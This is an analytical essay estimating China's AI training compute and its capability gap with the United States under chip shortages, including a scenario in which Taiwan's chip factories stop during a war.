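Laboratories need chips for experiments, failed runs and serving customers, as well as for the final training of a model. ChinaTalk's study of demand estimated that China uses 298 million H100e-hours a year for training. The study had raised DeepSeek's reported chip-hours by half to correct for suspected underreporting by Chinese companies. At 40% utilization, the total is about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, equivalent to pre-training V4-Pro more than forty times, and it is divided among at least twenty developers.

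He allowed only about 50 million of those hours for research beyond the production runs. That seems low, since Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and unreleased models. If final training instead gets a third of the 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the state concentrates it in three laboratories, each would have about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year.

Starting from the supply of chips gives a higher figure. About 450,000 H100e are in clusters suited to large runs. The deductions below are assumptions, chosen to show how quickly the number shrinks:

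- The armed forces take a fifth, leaving 360,000.
- Serving users takes half of the rest, leaving 180,000.
- Experiments and failed runs take two-thirds of that, leaving 60,000.

In a year at 40% utilization, 60,000 H100e perform 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 2.5 × 10²⁶ for each of three laboratories. If the armed forces instead took a tenth of the country's chips, all from the best clusters, each laboratory would have 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

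Each laboratory could therefore spend between 5 and 25 times V4-Pro's pre-training compute on final runs in a year. The low end is more believable because the price of H200 servers and the delays at Z.ai suggest that good chips are already scarce. Even the low end is close to GPT-5's training compute.

The ChinaTalk study estimates that surveillance, military-related and industrial AI together use 45,000 H100e running continuously, though this is its least certain figure. A war would certainly increase military demand. It would also free some chips, because foreign customers would lose access to Chinese services.

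### Better methods on the same chips

Laboratories also find ways to get the same result from less computing. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues compared models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At that pace, better methods reduce the computing needed 2.8-fold in one year and about 23-fold in three. The chip stock changes far less over three years. It grows 2.2-fold if production continues and 1.5-fold if production halves, and it shrinks by 17% if production stops.

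However, some of that progress may depend on having more chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the same innovations on small models. Ho's estimate implied a 22,000-fold gain over the eleven years, but these innovations and others from the literature explained less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. Most of the remainder came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run. A 100-fold gain in eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year, or 3.4-fold in three years.

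That lower figure is probably too pessimistic for China. A laboratory with tens of thousands of H100s is not working at small scale, and the study covers pre-training, while many recent gains have come from post-training. The figure is still a fair caution, because methods that help only in larger runs would be less useful to a country whose chip stock has stopped growing.

Developing new training methods also takes computing power. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that researchers could have developed about half of them on eight H100s. The computing power required for the more demanding innovations was doubling every year. Small tests can also miss problems that appear only in large runs, as happened with ByteDance's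 hyper-connections. A blockaded China could therefore keep producing ideas that need little computing power at close to its present rate, but it would test fewer of them at full scale.

AI systems that can do research, including writing and checking code for experiments, could make a chip shortage matter either less or more. The shortage will matter less if these systems can replace large experiments with careful reasoning or many small tests. If large experiments remain essential, the systems will mostly increase the number of experiments waiting to run on the same chips.

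In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four laboratories, including DeepSeek, to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing. The answer was "easily" in one version of their model and "hardly at all" in another. Whichever is right, AI agents need chips to run, so the country with more chips can run more of them.

### If Taiwan's factories stop

Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, according to Bloomberg Economics, and a far larger share of AI accelerators. A war between the United States and China would very likely stop that production even if no one bombed the factories, because they depend on imported chemicals and fuel and on foreign engineers. American companies would then lose most of their supply of new chips.

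Some AI forecasters have argued online that this would help China catch up. The United States relies on Taiwan for nearly all its accelerators, while Huawei's come from factories on the mainland, which an enemy could stop only by attacking Chinese territory. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* similarly describes American dependence on Taiwan as a potential advantage for China, and finds that Washington would have no good options if it had not built factories elsewhere in time.

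Others in these discussions expect China to suffer more than the United States. China would lose foreign tools and materials, and also smuggled and rented Nvidia chips, since those are made in Taiwan too. The United States would keep its existing chips, TSMC's factory in Arizona and Intel's factories. Capturing TSMC would not help China much, because foreign suppliers would stop servicing the machines and many of the engineers would leave or refuse to cooperate.

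The installed stocks favour the second group. About 20 million H100e had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the total tripled that year, so about 13 million of them were sold in 2025. Epoch AI finds that sales have since grown about 2.5-fold a year, which implies roughly 33 million in 2026 and a world total a little above 50 million. Epoch AI also derives from customs records that 72% of H100e are in the United States. If that share holds, American data centres would have about 37 million, fifteen times China's 2.5 million.

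The same customs records put China's share at about 10%. If that share still held at the end of 2026, China would have 5 million H100e, and the American advantage would shrink to about seven to one. China's share has probably fallen this year as American purchases surged, but the discrepancy is a reason to take the upper half of the range for China's stock seriously.

The table shows how many times larger the American stock would be after three years if it started out fifteen times larger. It uses the same 6% failure rate for both countries.

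| Chinese production | America gets no new chips | America gets a tenth of its 2026 supply each year |
|---|---|---|
| Continues as forecast | 6 | 7 |
| Halves | 8 | 10 |
| Stops | 15 | 18 |

If China's factories kept running, the loss of Taiwan would narrow America's lead in chips but leave it very large. Even if America never received another accelerator and China added 1.4 million H100e a year, China would need about fifteen years to match America's stock. It would catch up much sooner only if its production reached something like the 12 to 18 million H100e a year in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030.

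America would also be unlikely to go without new chips for long. TSMC planned its first Arizona factory for 20,000 wafers a month. If each wafer produced 20 finished Blackwells, worth 2.5 H100e apiece, a tenth of that capacity would supply 1.2 million H100e a year, more than Huawei's forecast for 2027. Turning the wafers into accelerators would be difficult, because most of the advanced packaging takes place in Taiwan and the packaging company Amkor does not expect its Arizona plant to start production until 2028. High-bandwidth memory would have to come from South Korea, close to the fighting, though it is light enough to ship by air. American supply might therefore almost disappear for a year or more before it recovered.

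If Taiwan somehow kept supplying the United States, American data centres would add about 60 million H100e in the first year at the recent growth rate. The American stock would then be more than thirty times China's.

### Improving, keeping pace and catching up

As a crude rule, each tenfold increase in what Epoch AI and others call effective compute (training compute multiplied by improvements in methods) adds about 13 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The frontier has gained 14 points a year while training compute grew about fourfold a year and methods improved about 2.8-fold, which together make an elevenfold annual increase in effective compute. The rule assumes that further increases in effective compute add points at the same rate and that training compute grows in line with the stock of chips.

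| Chinese production | Three-year gain if methods improve 2.8-fold a year | Three-year gain if they improve 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Continues as forecast | 23 points | 12 points |
| Halves | 20 points | 9 points |
| Stops | 17 points | 6 points |

Chinese models would keep improving in every case. In the worst case, three years of work would gain only what the frontier now gains in about five months. The speed of research makes more difference than the number of new chips. Combining the chips of five equal laboratories in one could add another 9 points, but only once, and it would carry the risks of relying on a single laboratory.

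Keeping a constant distance from the American frontier would be much harder. If American progress continued at its present rate, China would need to gain 42 points in three years. With production halved, it would gain about 7 points in the first year, and its initial lag of six to nine months would grow by about six months. After three years, the lag would be more than two years even if methods improved at the faster rate, and about three years at the slower rate. Losing access to American models to copy from could increase the lag further.

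If Taiwan's factories stopped, China's lag might hardly change. With a flat stock of chips and the faster improvement in methods, American laboratories would gain about 18 points in three years, close to China's gain. They could also take chips from other American users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used only 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped American developers together used less than half. Much of the rest served advertising, video recommendations and cloud customers. Quadrupling the two leading companies' compute would add about 8 points, roughly what China could gain by pooling its own chips.

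To catch up, China would have to gain about 8 points more than the United States. Under the rule, this could happen if Taiwan stops supplying chips, Chinese factories produce as much as forecast, China pools its chips well and American chips stay with the companies that now use them. The last condition is the least likely. American companies could buy or rent chips from one another without a government order, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e. That is more than half the combined computing power of all the clusters in China suited to large training runs.
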